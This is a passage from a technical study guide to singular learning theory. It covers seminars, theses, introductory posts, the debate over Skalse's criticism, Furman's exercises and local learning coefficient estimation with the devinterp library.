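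*Blow-up Algorithm for Sum-of-Products Polynomials and Real Log Canonical Thresholds* (2023) assumes a polynomial with the same threshold as K and derives upper bounds on λ from it. A simpler method works for the two-unit example. Near a point where b₁ = b₂ = 0 and a₁ and a₂ are non-zero with different absolute values, we can replace the coordinate b₂ with P₀ = a₁b₁ + a₂b₂. Where P₀ = 0, the other polynomial, P₁, is a non-zero multiple of b₁³. The ideal is therefore ⟨P₀, b₁³⟩, and λ is the same as for P₀² + b₁⁶, which gives 1/2 + 1/6 = 2/3. A blow-up shows that λ is not smaller at any other true parameter.

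A network with one unit has λ = 1/2, so the second unit doubles the number of weights but adds only 1/6 to λ.

### The theses by Wong and Farrugia-Roberts

Murfet's website, The Rising Sea, lists several master's theses from these years. Two deal directly with the geometry of small networks. (Liam Carroll's, on phase transitions, led to a series of introductory posts.)

Wong's thesis, *From Analytic to Algebraic: The Algebraic Geometry of Two Layer Neural Networks* (May 2022), shares its title with the seminar's three-part series and is the natural text to read alongside it. It shows how to find λ with algebra once the analysis is done. The subject requires ideals, the basis theorem and convergent power series, so the thesis suits readers who have taken a course in abstract algebra and know some analysis. Others could start with Lin's slides, which introduce ideals through examples. metauni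 also taught an introductory class on algebraic geometry in June 2022.

Farrugia-Roberts's *Structural Degeneracy in Neural Networks* (October 2022) suits people with a background in computer science. He presented it in seminar 24, and the recording lasts an hour and three quarters. He has since published shorter papers on the same questions. *Functional Equivalence and Path Connectivity of Reducible Hyperbolic Tangent Networks* studies the set of all weights that give a network the same function. For almost all weights this set is simple and well known. The exceptions are networks with redundant hidden units, which he calls reducible.

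The two-unit network shows what this involves. Its output is zero for every input in two situations:

- Both units are idle. Each has either a zero incoming weight or a zero outgoing weight, which gives four combinations.
- The units cancel. Either b₁ = b₂ and a₁ = −a₂, or b₁ = −b₂ and a₁ = a₂.

Each of the six possibilities is a plane in the four-dimensional space of weights. Farrugia-Roberts (2024) generalizes this in *Losslessly Compressible Neural Network Parameters*. He defines the rank of a set of weights as the fewest hidden units needed to reproduce its function exactly, and shows that the weights up to a given rank form a union of linear subspaces. He also gives efficient algorithms for computing the rank and for compressing a network as far as possible.

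Most of this needs only linear algebra and some comfort with proofs, so a machine learning student can get a concrete picture of the true parameters without learning about ideals or blow-ups. But the picture doesn't determine λ. Each of the six planes has two directions leading away from it, so the rule for minimally singular models gives λ = 1. This is correct at typical points of five planes. On the sixth, where b₁ = b₂ = 0, both units behave almost like multiples of x and can nearly cancel, so K grows only like a sixth power in one direction, which lowers λ to 2/3 there. Students would miss this if they read only Farrugia-Roberts, though with the algebra alone they may find λ without seeing which networks are responsible.

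Exactly reducible weights are rare, but Farrugia-Roberts notes that his compression operations also have implications for nearby weights, which may be approximately compressible.

### Learning from the recordings

Video sites often shuffle the recordings, but someone who arrives late can put them in order using the numbers in the titles. The subjects alternate, so a sensible order for the free energy formula is seminars 1, 2, 3, 5, 7, 10, 12 and 13. Seminars 4, 6, 8, 9 and 23 form a separate course on finding λ, and 16 and 24 are the best choice for people mainly interested in networks.

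The seminars require roughly the mathematics Watanabe expected of his Tokyo students, plus more algebra. Seminars 1 to 3 should be manageable with calculus, linear algebra and probability. For the algebraic seminars, viewers need to be able to follow arguments about rings and ideals, and the main theorems use the analysis from the 2009 book. People watching the recordings can't ask about a missing step as live participants can, so they have to find it in a book.

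Practice is the weakest part of the seminars. The recordings include a 35-minute "working session", but none of the titles in the table mentions exercises or solutions. Lin's problem sets and repeating the calculation above with three hidden units would each fill some of the gap. LessWrong's page *Singular learning theory* reproduces the seminar's reading list, which starts with Watanabe's two books, then gives the Melbourne theses, the 2020 paper and Lin's thesis. A newcomer can see from the list what the organisers consider relevant, but not which chapters go with which recording.

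Timaeus lists metauni under "Bonus" in *Learn about SLT*, which seems right for most people. The recordings are most useful to someone who is already reading the 2009 book or a thesis and wants to hear a mathematician explain a difficult part slowly.

### From learning seminar to research seminar

The seminars had begun to move towards research by late 2022, with seminar 20 on scaling laws and seminar 21 on in-context learning, a language model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its prompt. Seminars 31, 32 and 46 returned to in-context learning. A newcomer who starts with one of these instead of the first recording will find a discussion of current problems and few definitions.

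Murfet writes on MATS's mentor page, *Dan Murfet, Jesse Hoogland*, that he left academia in early 2025 to direct research at Timaeus. The seminar continued, and in May 2025 it was the only event on metauni's schedule not suspended. metauni still described it as a learning seminar on Watanabe's theory.

The weekly Singular Learning Theory Seminar is also open to graduate students, academics and guests from industry, and anyone can join its mailing list. It includes introductory lectures, paper presentations, invited talks and research updates, and covers the science of deep learning more broadly. Recordings that Timaeus labels "SLT Seminar" include a July 2025 talk by Jesse Hoogland on applying the theory to AI safety and one by Murfet called "Programs as Singularities". *Geometry of Program Synthesis*, an earlier paper by Murfet, James Clift and James Wallbridge on the same subject, was written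 in the same month as the 2020 paper on deep learning.

In November 2025, Murfet, Wei and the mathematician Geordie Williamson organised a focus period at the University of Sydney on the mathematics of AI safety. They wanted to help mathematicians who would like to contribute but have no clear way into the subject. The programme went beyond Watanabe's theory and included a session on Solomonoff induction, an idealised method of prediction that weighs every computable hypothesis by its simplicity.

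## The 2023 summit lectures and the written introductions around them

The metauni seminars mainly helped people who were already working through Watanabe's books. The Singular Learning Theory and Alignment Summit, which began on 19 June 2023, was for alignment researchers new to the theory. Jesse Hoogland had published an introductory essay in January, and Liam Carroll published a five-part introduction in June. Both introductions explain the free energy formula without proving it and apply it to neural networks.

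### The summit

The first week, called the Primer, ran online, with tutorials live-streamed from the Topos Institute, a mathematical research institute in Berkeley. The second week was in person at a Berkeley inn and ended at the start of July. The announced speakers included Daniel Murfet, Susan Wei, Shaowei Lin, Hoogland and Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel. In *Singular Learning Theory and Alignment Summit 2023*, Lin (2023) described the Primer as an introduction to the theory and the related statistical physics that also outlined a research agenda for alignment.

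| Primer subject | Use | Who may not have studied it |
|---|---|---|
| Thermodynamics | Free energy, and phases as the states that minimise it | Computer scientists, many mathematicians |
| Catastrophe theory | How minima appear, merge and vanish as a parameter varies | Nearly everyone |
| Algebraic geometry | Resolution of singularities, λ | Computer scientists, physicists |
| Singular learning theory | The free energy formula | Nearly everyone |
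| Experiments | Trying the theory on networks | Pure mathematicians |
| Alignment and mechanistic interpretability | Why anyone wants to detect new structure inside a network | Most people outside the field |

The organisers said the Primer would be approachable for anyone with the equivalent of a technical undergraduate degree, such as computer science, mathematics or physics. That seems fair for understanding what the formula means, since the calculations for small examples need only calculus. But none of those degrees covers the whole table, and a week is a short time to fill gaps in two or three subjects. The list doesn't include empirical processes, and neither do the titles of the metauni seminars.

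The second week focused on the algebraic geometry behind *Toy Models of Superposition*, a 2022 paper from Anthropic about small networks that represent more features than they have dimensions. The week also included research talks and open discussions. A weekend hackathon let people build tools based on the theory.

The summit produced over 20 hours of recorded lectures, but they may be hard to find. One reader of Carroll's series reported a 404 error from its link to the YouTube channel. Carroll wrote the series as a companion to the Primer, so it is the obvious place to learn the mathematics without the recordings. It contains little on alignment. He had planned a final part on that subject, but the material became a separate post, *Towards Developmental Interpretability*, which appeared in July.

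### Hoogland's essay

Carroll recommends reading Hoogland's *Neural networks generalize because of this one weird trick* before his own series. It is a high-level overview that LessWrong expects to take 15 minutes. Joar Skalse, an AI safety researcher who attended the summit, later singled out one line of it. Skalse (2023), in *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*, quotes the line as

Complex Singularities ⟺ Fewer Parameters ⟺ Simpler Functions ⟺ Better Generalization.

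These links are not equally well supported. The theory supports reading a lower λ as fewer effective parameters and, when the best available loss is the same, as better Bayesian prediction. But Watanabe has not proved that a parameter with a low λ computes a simple function. In a comment on Skalse's post, Murfet called Hoogland's title "clickbaity" but defended the essay. The essay lists many obstacles and describes the theory only as a promising route to understanding generalisation.

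### Carroll's five posts

Carroll's series, *Distilling Singular Learning Theory*, comes from his 2021 master's thesis, *Phase Transitions in Neural Networks*. His *Singular Learning Theory (SLT)* provides the code for the thesis experiments.

| Part | Subject | Main examples | What Carroll quotes or only sketches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Overview | None | All results |
| 1 | λ as effective dimension | w₁², ½w₁²w₂², w⁴ | Hironaka's theorem, the general volume formula |
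| 2 | Free energy, accuracy and complexity | A curve with two minima | The free energy formula, the loss on new data |
| 3 | Why ReLU networks are singular | Networks with one or two hidden units | The classification of equivalent weights, proved in the thesis |
| 4 | Phase transitions | Networks with two or three hidden units | Watanabe's bound for ReLU networks |

Carroll says readers need only basic Bayesian statistics and multivariable calculus, which is accurate for the examples. LessWrong's reading-time estimates add up to 72 minutes, but checking the calculations will take much longer.

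Part 1 derives the BIC from a Taylor expansion, which shows where the determinant of the Fisher matrix enters. It then calculates the volume where K < ε in the minimally singular case. Rescaling the coordinates by √ε shows that the exponent λ is half the number of directions in which K changes. For K = w⁴, the condition K < ε means |w| < ε^(1/4), so the exponent is 1/4, as if the model had half a parameter. This is probably the easiest introduction to λ in any of the materials, because it gets the fraction from a calculation instead of a definition.

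Carroll then mistakenly gives the general formula for the volume near any singularity as cε^λ plus smaller terms, omitting the logarithm that appears in his own example ½w₁²w₂², the cross. His method for finding λ from the ratio of two volumes is still correct.

Carroll (2023) begins part 2, *DSLT 2. Why Neural Networks obey Occam's Razor*, with polynomial regression. The BIC is 62.80 for a quadratic, 63.09 for a straight line and 87.22 for a polynomial of degree 15, so it correctly selects the quadratic that generated the data. Using the BIC requires comparing separate models. Carroll explains that in a singular model, regions of a single parameter space can have different complexities, and the comparison happens automatically in the posterior.

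His main example is K = (w + 1)²(w − 1)⁴. K is zero at both minima, but λ is 1/2 at w = −1 and 1/4 at w = 1. With a uniform prior and n = 1,000 data points, and ignoring noise, the region around w = 1 has about 16 times the posterior probability of the region around w = −1. This ratio grows like n^(1/4).

Two details in part 2 could confuse someone who goes on to read Watanabe. Carroll uses the name WBIC for nLₙ(w₀) + λ log n, the expression that Watanabe's WBIC estimates. Carroll also says that singular models always generalise better than regular ones with the same number of parameters. This holds only if the two models have equally good best parameters, and even then λ can equal d/2.

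Part 3 is the most self-contained. Carroll uses the rescaling symmetry of ReLU units, which came up with the 2020 Melbourne paper, to prove in a few lines that the Fisher matrix is degenerate everywhere. He also describes less obvious symmetries. For example,

ReLU(x − 1) + ReLU(−x − 1) + 2 = ReLU(1 − x) + ReLU(x + 1),

although every hidden unit on the right faces the opposite way from its counterpart on the left.

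One picture in part 3 is misleading. Carroll fits ReLU(w₁x) + ReLU(w₂x) to the function ReLU(x), so the true parameters form the line segment from (1, 0) to (0, 1). He suggests that the posterior favours the two ends, where one unit is idle, because the valley is slightly wider there. Apart from a constant factor in K, the area of the valley where K < ε is 2√ε + πε, and only the second term comes from the rounded ends. At ε = 0.0001 the ends add less than 2%. A small disc around an end contains about half as much of the valley as one around the midpoint, so the posterior gives the ends less weight. It does favour idle units when their biases and outgoing weights can vary too, as in part 4.

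### How a phase transition happens

In part 4, Carroll uses thermodynamics and catastrophe theory, which were both on the Primer's programme. He starts with boiling water. Liquid and vapour are both minima of the free energy, and the lower minimum switches from liquid to vapour at 100°C. In a statistical model, a phase is a region of parameter space around a singularity of interest. Its posterior probability is proportional to exp(−F), where F is the free energy calculated over that region alone.

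Suppose region A has a simple but slightly inaccurate solution and region B has a more accurate, more complex one. To leading order,

F(A) = nL(A) + λ(A) log n and F(B) = nL(B) + λ(B) log n.

Write ΔL = L(A) − L(B) and Δλ = λ(B) − λ(A), both positive. The difference F(A) − F(B) is nΔL − Δλ log n, so the two regions are equally probable when

nΔL = Δλ log n.

If ΔL is small compared with Δλ, this equation has two solutions. The smaller one is below n = 3, where the formula is meaningless. The posterior switches from A to B at the larger one, because n eventually grows faster than log n.

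| ΔL | Δλ | Switch at n = | Odds at half that n | Odds at twice that n |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1/4 | 120 | 1.5 to 1 for A | 2.8 to 1 for B |
| 0.001 | 1/4 | 1,885 | 2.2 to 1 for A | 5.5 to 1 for B |
| 0.01 | 10 | 9,118 | about 10¹⁷ to 1 for A | about 10³⁷ to 1 for B |

A small Δλ gives a gradual drift that barely counts as a phase transition, while Δλ = 10 gives an abrupt switch. This is one reason to expect the idea to be more useful for networks with many parameters than for the one-dimensional curves used to introduce it.

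The calculation leaves out the bounded terms. If they add 1 to F(B), the switch in the first row moves from 120 to 237. If they add 1 to F(A) instead, A never leads. Sampling noise also moves the switch. If B contains the truth and the data have Gaussian noise of unit variance, the difference in total loss varies between samples with a standard deviation of about √(2nΔL). In the last row this moves the switch by about 1,500 data points either way, and in the first row the noise is larger than nΔL. Carroll notes that his animations use K instead of the noisy Kₙ.

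Carroll calls this exchange between separate minima a first-order transition. He calls a transition second-order when minima merge, appear or vanish. If the minima of (w + 1)²(w − 1)⁴ move toward each other and meet at zero, K becomes w⁶ and λ falls to 1/6.

In his first network experiment, Carroll keeps n fixed and varies the true function, which has two ReLU units. Their incoming weights rotate towards each other as an angle θ increases, until a single unit can replace both at θ = π/2 ≈ 1.57. ΔL for the one-unit solution shrinks as θ increases, so the same equation predicts a switch before θ reaches π/2. Carroll sampled the posterior with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, using four runs of 20,000 samples for each true function, and found the switch at about θ = 1.26.

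In the second experiment, a true network with three units has two equivalent configurations at one setting of its weights. The configuration whose units cancel in the middle never had more posterior mass than the other. It disappeared as Carroll changed one of the weights, which is his example of a second-order transition.

These results agree with the theory, but they are not a precise test of it. Carroll identified the phases by looking at where the samples collected, without estimating λ. The theory's λ is not well defined for ReLU networks because K is not analytic, so he relies instead on Watanabe's upper bound, which counts the parameters in the smallest network that computes the true function. The bound is 9/2 before θ reaches π/2 and 5/2 when it does. Both values are too high because each unit can be rescaled freely. His standard normal prior also favours small weights and therefore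 idle units. He saw the same behaviour with a wider prior, but the sampler became unstable.

Carroll says that n isn't the same as the number of gradient steps, so none of this shows that a network passes through such phases during training. When readers of the series doubted its value, Carroll replied that the theory can predict why certain transitions happen in two-layer ReLU networks, and called this a seed for generalising to deeper ones.

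### Skalse's criticism

Other readers had objected earlier. One asked why anyone needed the machinery when it would be simpler to count how many settings of a finite-precision network produce each function. Counting captures the idea that functions with more parameter settings are more probable, but it doesn't account for the nearly correct settings, which determine λ. Another commenter called it a strawman to say that classical theory depends on the number of parameters, since the VC dimension, a standard measure of a model's capacity, depends on which functions the model can produce. The objection is fair, because Carroll's comparison is with the BIC, which is just one classical method.

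Skalse's criticism, published in November 2023, is more thorough. A network with 500,000 parameters can learn from 50,000 images of handwritten digits and do well on new ones, although it could also fit the same images and mislabel the new ones. Redundant parameters are therefore not enough to explain its success, and something must make it favour functions that generalise. Skalse argues that this depends on the prior and on the parameter-function map, which assigns a function to each setting of the weights, and that singular learning theory abstracts away from both. The theory's results also concern the limit of infinite data, where classical theory already explains why a well-behaved model generalises.

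His example is a polynomial with 15 parameters,

f(x) = θ₁ + θ₂θ₃x + θ₄θ₅θ₆x² + θ₇θ₈θ₉θ₁₀x³ + θ₁₁θ₁₂θ₁₃θ₁₄θ₁₅x⁴.

The data consist of the single point (1, 1). Skalse claims that a complex solution such as x⁴ has a lower λ than simpler ones, because the parameters can move in more directions without changing the solution.

The claim is wrong for this example. With Gaussian noise and at least five different input values, K has the same λ and m as the sum of the squared errors in the five coefficients. These errors involve separate parameters, so their learning coefficients add. Each contributes 1/2, whether or not the true coefficient is zero. Every polynomial therefore has λ = 5/2, as in ordinary quartic regression. The multiplicity is 11 for the constant function 1 and 7 for x⁴, so the log log n term favours the constant. If the only input is x = 1, λ is 1/2 at every solution, because changing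 θ₁ always changes f(1).

Skalse's general point still holds, though. In the model f(x) = (1 + b³)x⁴, with b between −2 and 2, the function x⁴ corresponds to b = 0, where K is proportional to b⁶ and λ is 1/6. The zero function corresponds to b = −1, where λ is 1/2, so the penalty is lower for the more complex function. The first person to reply to Skalse said it was unclear which of Skalse's polynomials had the lower coefficient, but accepted that such models exist.

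According to the same reply, λ differs from a function's Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest program for it. Halving the permitted error shrinks the volume of nearly correct parameters by a factor of about 2^λ, so specifying one of them takes about λ more bits. A low λ therefore means that refining a nearly correct parameter takes few extra bits, not that the function has a short description.

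Murfet then separated two questions:

- How can a model with too many parameters generalise at all, when the BIC suggests that it shouldn't?
- Why do neural networks in particular generalise on real data?

Murfet thought the theory came close to answering the first question, subject to doubts about finite data, gradient descent and relatively finite variance. He agreed that it did not answer the second, and Skalse said Murfet had described his criticism perfectly. Murfet still saw some progress on the second question. For Gibbs prediction, the expected loss on new data is about L₀ + (λ + ν)/n, where L₀ is roughly the best loss and ν is the singular fluctuation. The theory would then need to explain why L₀, λ and ν are all low for real networks and data.

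Murfet also called Skalse's criticism of the messaging fair, and said he had met people at the Berkeley summit who believed the theory had settled the second question. His account matters more for judging the introductions than the polynomial does, because it suggests that some learners left with a false belief about the main result. Carroll answered that almost nobody knew the theory when he was writing, so he had chosen to attract attention first and add qualifications later. He qualifies the claim in part 2, where he says that singular models *can* generalise well and that gradient descent may not find the regions the posterior prefers. GreaterWrong's *Singular learning theory* index still lists both introductions under their original titles.

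Several people defended a link between λ and simplicity in actual networks. A network with a spare hidden unit can represent a simple function in many ways, such as by switching off one unit or another. The tanh network from the first section behaves like this, with λ = 1/2 for the zero function and 1 for most others. One commenter noted that the polynomial's symmetries are much the same at every parameter, whereas a network has extra symmetries where it computes something simple. Skalse agreed that low λ probably goes with simplicity in neural networks. But he objected that this is an additional assumption, and that anyone who makes it no longer needs Watanabe's theorems to explain generalisation.

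Skalse's own explanation has a similar gap. Skalse argues that random weights are exponentially more likely to produce functions of low Kolmogorov complexity, and that training resembles random sampling from the weights that fit the data. A commenter pointed out that the mathematical argument for this bias gives only an upper bound on the probability of a complex function. The bound holds for any simple parameter-function map, including those of polynomial models that generalise badly, so it doesn't explain what is special about networks. Another commenter noted that polynomial regression can also improve as the degree rises past the point where it fits the data exactly, which weakens the contrast Skalse begins with.

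He also doubted that intersections of valleys dominate the posterior in practice, because that result requires K to be analytic. A small calculation supports him. For K = w₁²w₂² on the unit square, 42% of the area where K < 1/1,000,000 lies in the corner where both weights are below 0.1. If K is instead the smaller of w₁² and w₂², which has the same two valleys but is not analytic, the share is 10%.

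### What came later

In the same discussion, Murfet reported that the free energy formula had worked surprisingly well at fairly small n in the toy model of superposition, the subject of the summit's second week. He left open whether it would also work for large language models. He now thought the theory's value lay in explaining phase transitions and emerging structure, and Skalse agreed that it might help there.

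Later writers have continued both sides of the argument. Lucius Bushnaq's *Proof idea: SLT to AIT* (2025) tries to connect the theory with algorithmic information theory, the field that studies program length. He followed it that September with a post on how networks generalise outside their training distribution. *Learning zero, and what SLT gets wrong about it* is more sceptical. It accepts the geometric reading of estimates of λ for very symmetric tasks on simple models and for models with around 20 parameters. It argues that in other cases singularities alone are the wrong way to understand generalisation, because a slight change in the loss function can remove them. Carroll's networks are all small enough to fall within the 20-parameter exception.

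Newer introductions include Olli Järviniemi's 2024 dialogue and the first two parts of Agastya Agrawal's *Singular Learning Theory Comprehensive*, from 2026. Carroll's series is still a good place to start for anyone who can do calculus, provided they read Skalse's post and its comments right after part 2.

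## Timaeus's reading path, exercises and notebooks

Someone who has read Hoogland's essay and Carroll's posts can explain the free energy formula and find λ for a simple curve, but can't yet measure anything in a trained network. Timaeus, a non-profit that started in October 2023 to apply singular learning theory to AI alignment, offers a reading path that goes that far. Hoogland, its executive director, told Filan (2024), in *38.2*, that it works on applications of the theory. (It has since joined with alignment researchers from the UK AI Security Institute to form an organisation called Resolution.)

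The path, *Learn about SLT*, starts with a dialogue that introduces the theory and two texts on its relevance to alignment. It then divides. People with a background in mathematics, physics or statistical learning theory take the theoretical route:

1. Read Carroll's five posts.
2. Do Zach Furman's exercises with pen and paper.
3. Go on to Watanabe's 2022 survey, research papers and the two textbooks.

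People who know machine learning take the applied route:

1. Read how to estimate the local learning coefficient (LLC), in the paper by Lau and colleagues, a distillation of it, and a 2024 paper by Furman and Edmund Lau that tests the method on deep linear networks.
2. Run the notebooks in devinterp, Timaeus's Python library.
3. Read at least the distillations of two papers that use the LLC to follow a network's development, one on the toy model of superposition and one on in-context learning.
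4. Estimate the LLC of their own models.

The theoretical route has a large gap after the second step. Carroll and Furman require calculus and some linear algebra, and the next proofs a learner meets are Watanabe's. Lin's slides and thesis would help there, but Timaeus doesn't list them. The applied route unfortunately leaves out the exercises, one of which derives the formula that applied learners spend most of their time using.

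### Furman's exercises

Furman published 19 exercises on 30 August 2024 and marked six as essential. Working through all 19 would probably take several days.

| Exercises | Subjects | Kind of work |
|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | Normal distributions with mean μ or μ³ | Calculus, plots |
| 4–6 | Redundant parameters, products of powers | Calculus, plots |
| 7–8 | Linear regression, two-layer linear networks | Linear algebra |
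| 9 | The LLC at two different minima | Calculus |
| 10–13 | Finite samples, temperature, free energy, phase transitions | Programming, plots |
| 14–17 | Fisher matrix, Hessian, changes of coordinates | Proofs |
| 18–19 | Estimators, effect of the prior | Derivations |

Many of them use a normal distribution of unit variance and change only how the parameters determine its mean. If the mean is μ and the true mean is zero, K = μ²/2 and λ = 1/2. If the mean is μ³, the model contains the same distributions, but K = μ⁶/2 and λ = 1/6. Because K is easy to write down, a learner can concentrate on how λ behaves.

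Exercise 10 is the most useful of the essential ones. It asks for the volume of nearly correct parameters twice, once using K and once using the loss on a sample. In the μ³ model, the sample loss has its minimum where μ³ = x̄, and the sample mean x̄ is almost never exactly zero. The loss is therefore quadratic near its minimum, and the volume shrinks like ε^(1/2) instead of ε^(1/6). The correct exponent appears only when ε is well above x̄²/2, which is typically about 1/(2n). A learner who measures λ from the sample loss at very small ε will get 1/2, the value for a regular model.

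In Exercise 8, Furman asks learners to simplify Aoyagi and Watanabe's published formula for the λ of a network that multiplies its input by two n × n matrices. The simplified formula is λ = (n + r)(3n − r)/8, plus 1/8 if n + r is odd, where r is the rank of the true product. For n = 10, the network has 200 parameters, but λ is only 50 at full rank, 47 at rank five and 37.5 at rank zero. These values are good tests for code that estimates λ by sampling.

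Exercise 15 contains the only question marked as hard, a proof that λ is at least half the rank of the Fisher matrix. Lin's upper bound is (r + d)/4, where r is now that rank, so λ lies between r/2 and (r + d)/4. The rank alone doesn't determine λ. In the models with means μ³ and μ⁵, the Fisher matrix is zero at μ = 0, but λ is 1/6 for the first and 1/10 for the second.

Furman's exercises come with hints but no solutions. Learners check the formula for λ only on a model whose K is already a product of powers, so they never do a blow-up. None of the exercises cover prediction error, WAIC or relatively finite variance.

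### Exercise 18, solved

The exercise starts from the posterior at inverse temperature β, whose density is proportional to exp(−nβLₙ(w))φ(w). Z(β) is the integral of that expression over w, and F(β) = −log Z(β). Let w be a random draw from this posterior, and let X = nLₙ(w) be its total loss.

Furman first asks for the moment generating function of X. Multiplying the density by e^(sX) replaces β with β − s, so

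E[e^(sX)] = Z(β − s)/Z(β).

Differentiating i times and setting s = 0 gives the moments,

E[Xⁱ] = (−1)ⁱ Z⁽ⁱ⁾(β)/Z(β).

The next part asks for the cumulants, which are the derivatives at s = 0 of the logarithm of the same function. That logarithm is F(β) − F(β − s), so the i-th cumulant is (−1)^(i+1) F⁽ⁱ⁾(β). The first cumulant is the mean, and therefore

E[nLₙ(w)] = F′(β).

Furman now lets learners use the approximation F(β) ≈ nβSₙ + λ log(nβ), where Sₙ is the loss of the true distribution on the sample, and assume that it survives differentiation. Then

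E[nLₙ(w)] ≈ nSₙ + λ/β.

To estimate the ordinary free energy, F(1) ≈ nSₙ + λ log n, the right β is the one that makes λ/β equal to λ log n. This gives β = 1/log n, the temperature in Watanabe's WBIC. Rearranging instead for λ gives

λ ≈ nβ(E[Lₙ(w)] − Sₙ).

This estimator works at any β where the approximation to F is accurate, so β doesn't have to be 1/log n here.

A learner can also use the second cumulant to check the estimate of λ from the mean, though Furman doesn't ask for this. The variance of X is −F″(β), or about λ/β², so nβLₙ(w) should have a variance of about λ. The losses must come from the full data set for this check, because small random batches add variance of their own.

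### Sampling near the trained weights

Lau and colleagues adapt this to one trained network with weights w*. They estimate its LLC as

λ̂ = nβ(E[Lₙ(w)] − Lₙ(w*)), with β = 1/log n,

where the average is over weights near w*. The distillation on the applied route, *You're Measuring Model Complexity Wrong*, by Hoogland and Stan van Wingerden, calls the LLC "arguably the correct measure of model complexity". A more detailed guide, *Learning coefficient estimation the details*, explains the estimator as a method of moments: choose a distribution that has λ as a parameter, sample from it, compute an average and solve for λ.

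The samples come from stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD). One step is

w ← w − (ε/2)·[nβ∇L_B(w) + γ(w − w*)] + √ε·z.

L_B is the loss on a random batch of data, ε is the step size and z is fresh Gaussian noise. The gradient term pushes the weights towards lower loss, as in training, and the noise spreads them out. The term with γ pulls them back towards w*, because otherwise they could drift to a different solution.

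The pull also affects the answer. Take a direction in which the loss is hv²/2 at distance v from w*. It should contribute 1/2 to λ, however small the curvature h is, provided that it isn't zero. Under the pull, v has variance 1/(nβh + γ), so the direction actually contributes

½·nβh/(nβh + γ).

Here are the contributions with γ = 1. The larger nβ is the value of n/log n for 60,000 data points.

| Curvature h | nβ = 30 | nβ = 5,453 |
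|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.484 | 0.500 |
| 0.01 | 0.115 | 0.491 |
| 0.0001 | 0.001 | 0.176 |

The estimate therefore counts the directions that matter at a resolution set by nβ and γ. LLC estimates for two checkpoints of the same network are comparable if the settings are the same, but an LLC reported without its settings means very little.

### A first run with devinterp

Van Wingerden, Hoogland and colleagues (2024) point users of version 1.2.0 of the *DevInterp* library to notebooks on grokking, diagnostics and calibrating the settings. In grokking, a network fits its training data early but does well on new data only much later. *Here's a quick interesting-seeming devinterp result* reports that, over training in the grokking notebook, the LLC clearly tracks how well the network generalises to new data of the same kind. The post calls this surprising because the theory's prediction is about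 Bayesian learning, not gradient descent.

Version 2.0 of *DevInterp* (Snell, Wind and colleagues, 2026) has since replaced the functions for estimating the LLC, so learners who open a notebook written for version 1 should install version 1. The new starting point is a script that computes the LLC of Qwen2.5-0.5B, a language model with about half a billion parameters. In the accompanying example, the learner supplies a model and a set of token sequences of equal length, then chooses four numbers.

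| Setting | Value in the example | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| `n_beta` | 30 | nβ, which multiplies the loss |
| `lr` | 0.001 | Step size ε |
| `num_chains` | 4 | Separate sampling runs, all starting at w* |
| `num_draws` | 200 | Samples from each run |

The output consists of an average LLC, an LLC for each chain and the loss at every step.

The value of `n_beta` may confuse readers who have just learned that β = 1/log n, because under that rule nβ would be 30 for a data set of only about 150 points. Timaeus' documentation for version 1, *devinterp.slt package*, says that the default is computed from the batch size, so a batch of 512 gives 82 whatever the size of the data set. The documentation also calls this number a temperature, although a larger value makes the distribution narrower.

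Exercise 18 shows why other values of nβ can be legitimate, and the step size gives a practical reason for keeping nβ small. In a direction with curvature h, plain SGLD is stable only if ε(nβh + γ) is below 4. With ε = 0.001 and γ = 1, this allows curvatures up to 133 when nβ = 30, but only up to 0.73 when nβ = 5,453. However, a small nβ also produces worse networks, because the samples' average loss exceeds the trained network's by λ̂/(nβ). An estimate of λ̂ = 100 at nβ = 30 means an extra loss of 3.3, which is comparable to the whole loss of a small language model on ordinary text. Samples with that much extra loss are hard to describe as near the trained network in any useful sense.

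Learners can make several checks before believing the average.

**The loss should level off.** The chains start at w*, so the loss of early samples is too low. In the example above, with one step per draw and γ = 1, averaging from the first step gives 84% of the eventual value in a direction with h = 1 but only 12% with h = 0.01. Discarding some initial steps (burn-in) helps. The version 1 documentation lists a warning for runs with fewer burn-in steps than draws, yet the defaults are 100 draws and no burn-in.

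**The chains should agree.** According to a comment on *Interpreting complexity*, SGLD with bad settings gives significantly different estimates in each chain. Agreement is weaker evidence that the settings are good, because all the chains start in the same place and could all be too short.

**The estimate should be positive.** If w* is not a minimum, the sampler can find weights with a lower loss, which pulls λ̂ down. In an otherwise flat direction, a slope of g subtracts (nβg)²/γ from λ̂. For g = 0.01 and γ = 1, this is 0.09 at nβ = 30 but 100 at nβ = 1,000. Version 1 reports the share of steps with a lower loss than the starting point.

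**The steps should be small enough.** Large steps inflate the estimate before they make the sampler diverge. With the example's settings, the contribution at curvature 50 is about 60% too high. A more exact sampler corrects this error by rejecting some proposed steps, and Version 1 can report how often that sampler would have accepted the steps SGLD took.

The loss at w* can also introduce error. If the user doesn't supply it, version 1 estimates it by averaging over as many batches as there are chains. With ten batches of 512 examples, and a loss whose standard deviation across examples is 1, the error in λ̂ is about 1.1. That hardly matters when the LLC is 100, but it is too large for a test on a model whose λ is 1/2.

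Van Wingerden and colleagues called LLC estimation "more of an art than a science". Snell and colleagues still warn that all sampling is sensitive to the settings, and link to a guide on choosing them. The main functions in version 2.0 assume a language model, so a beginner who wants to start with a linear network whose λ is known has to use the lower-level sampler and write the evaluation code.

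### What learners do next

In the guided version of *Learn about SLT*, Timaeus suggests the notebooks as starting points for further investigation, and some newcomers have used its materials that way. *Estimating effective dimensionality of MNIST models*, a project from Timaeus's list of suggestions, trained two kinds of network with about 120,000 parameters each to recognise handwritten digits. It used nine versions of the task, starting with only zeros and ones and adding a digit each time, to see how the LLC changes with difficulty.

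Another newcomer adapted a devinterp notebook to small models with layer normalisation, a common way of rescaling activations inside a network. *Minor interpretability exploration 4* reports that large drops in the loss came with large spikes in the LLC, but does not claim a major insight. Both are good first projects because they are small and build on working code, though neither requires the learner to predict an LLC before measuring it.

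*When does the local learning coefficient track circuit* reports a useful experimental test of whether the LLC shows when a network forms a circuit, a group of components that together carry out a computation. The post concludes that the strongest claims for the LLC as a circuit detector on its own are "basically a mirage". The grokking result doesn't contradict this, because a change in the LLC can coincide with better generalisation without showing which circuit is responsible, or whether there is one.

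### The theory that applied learners miss

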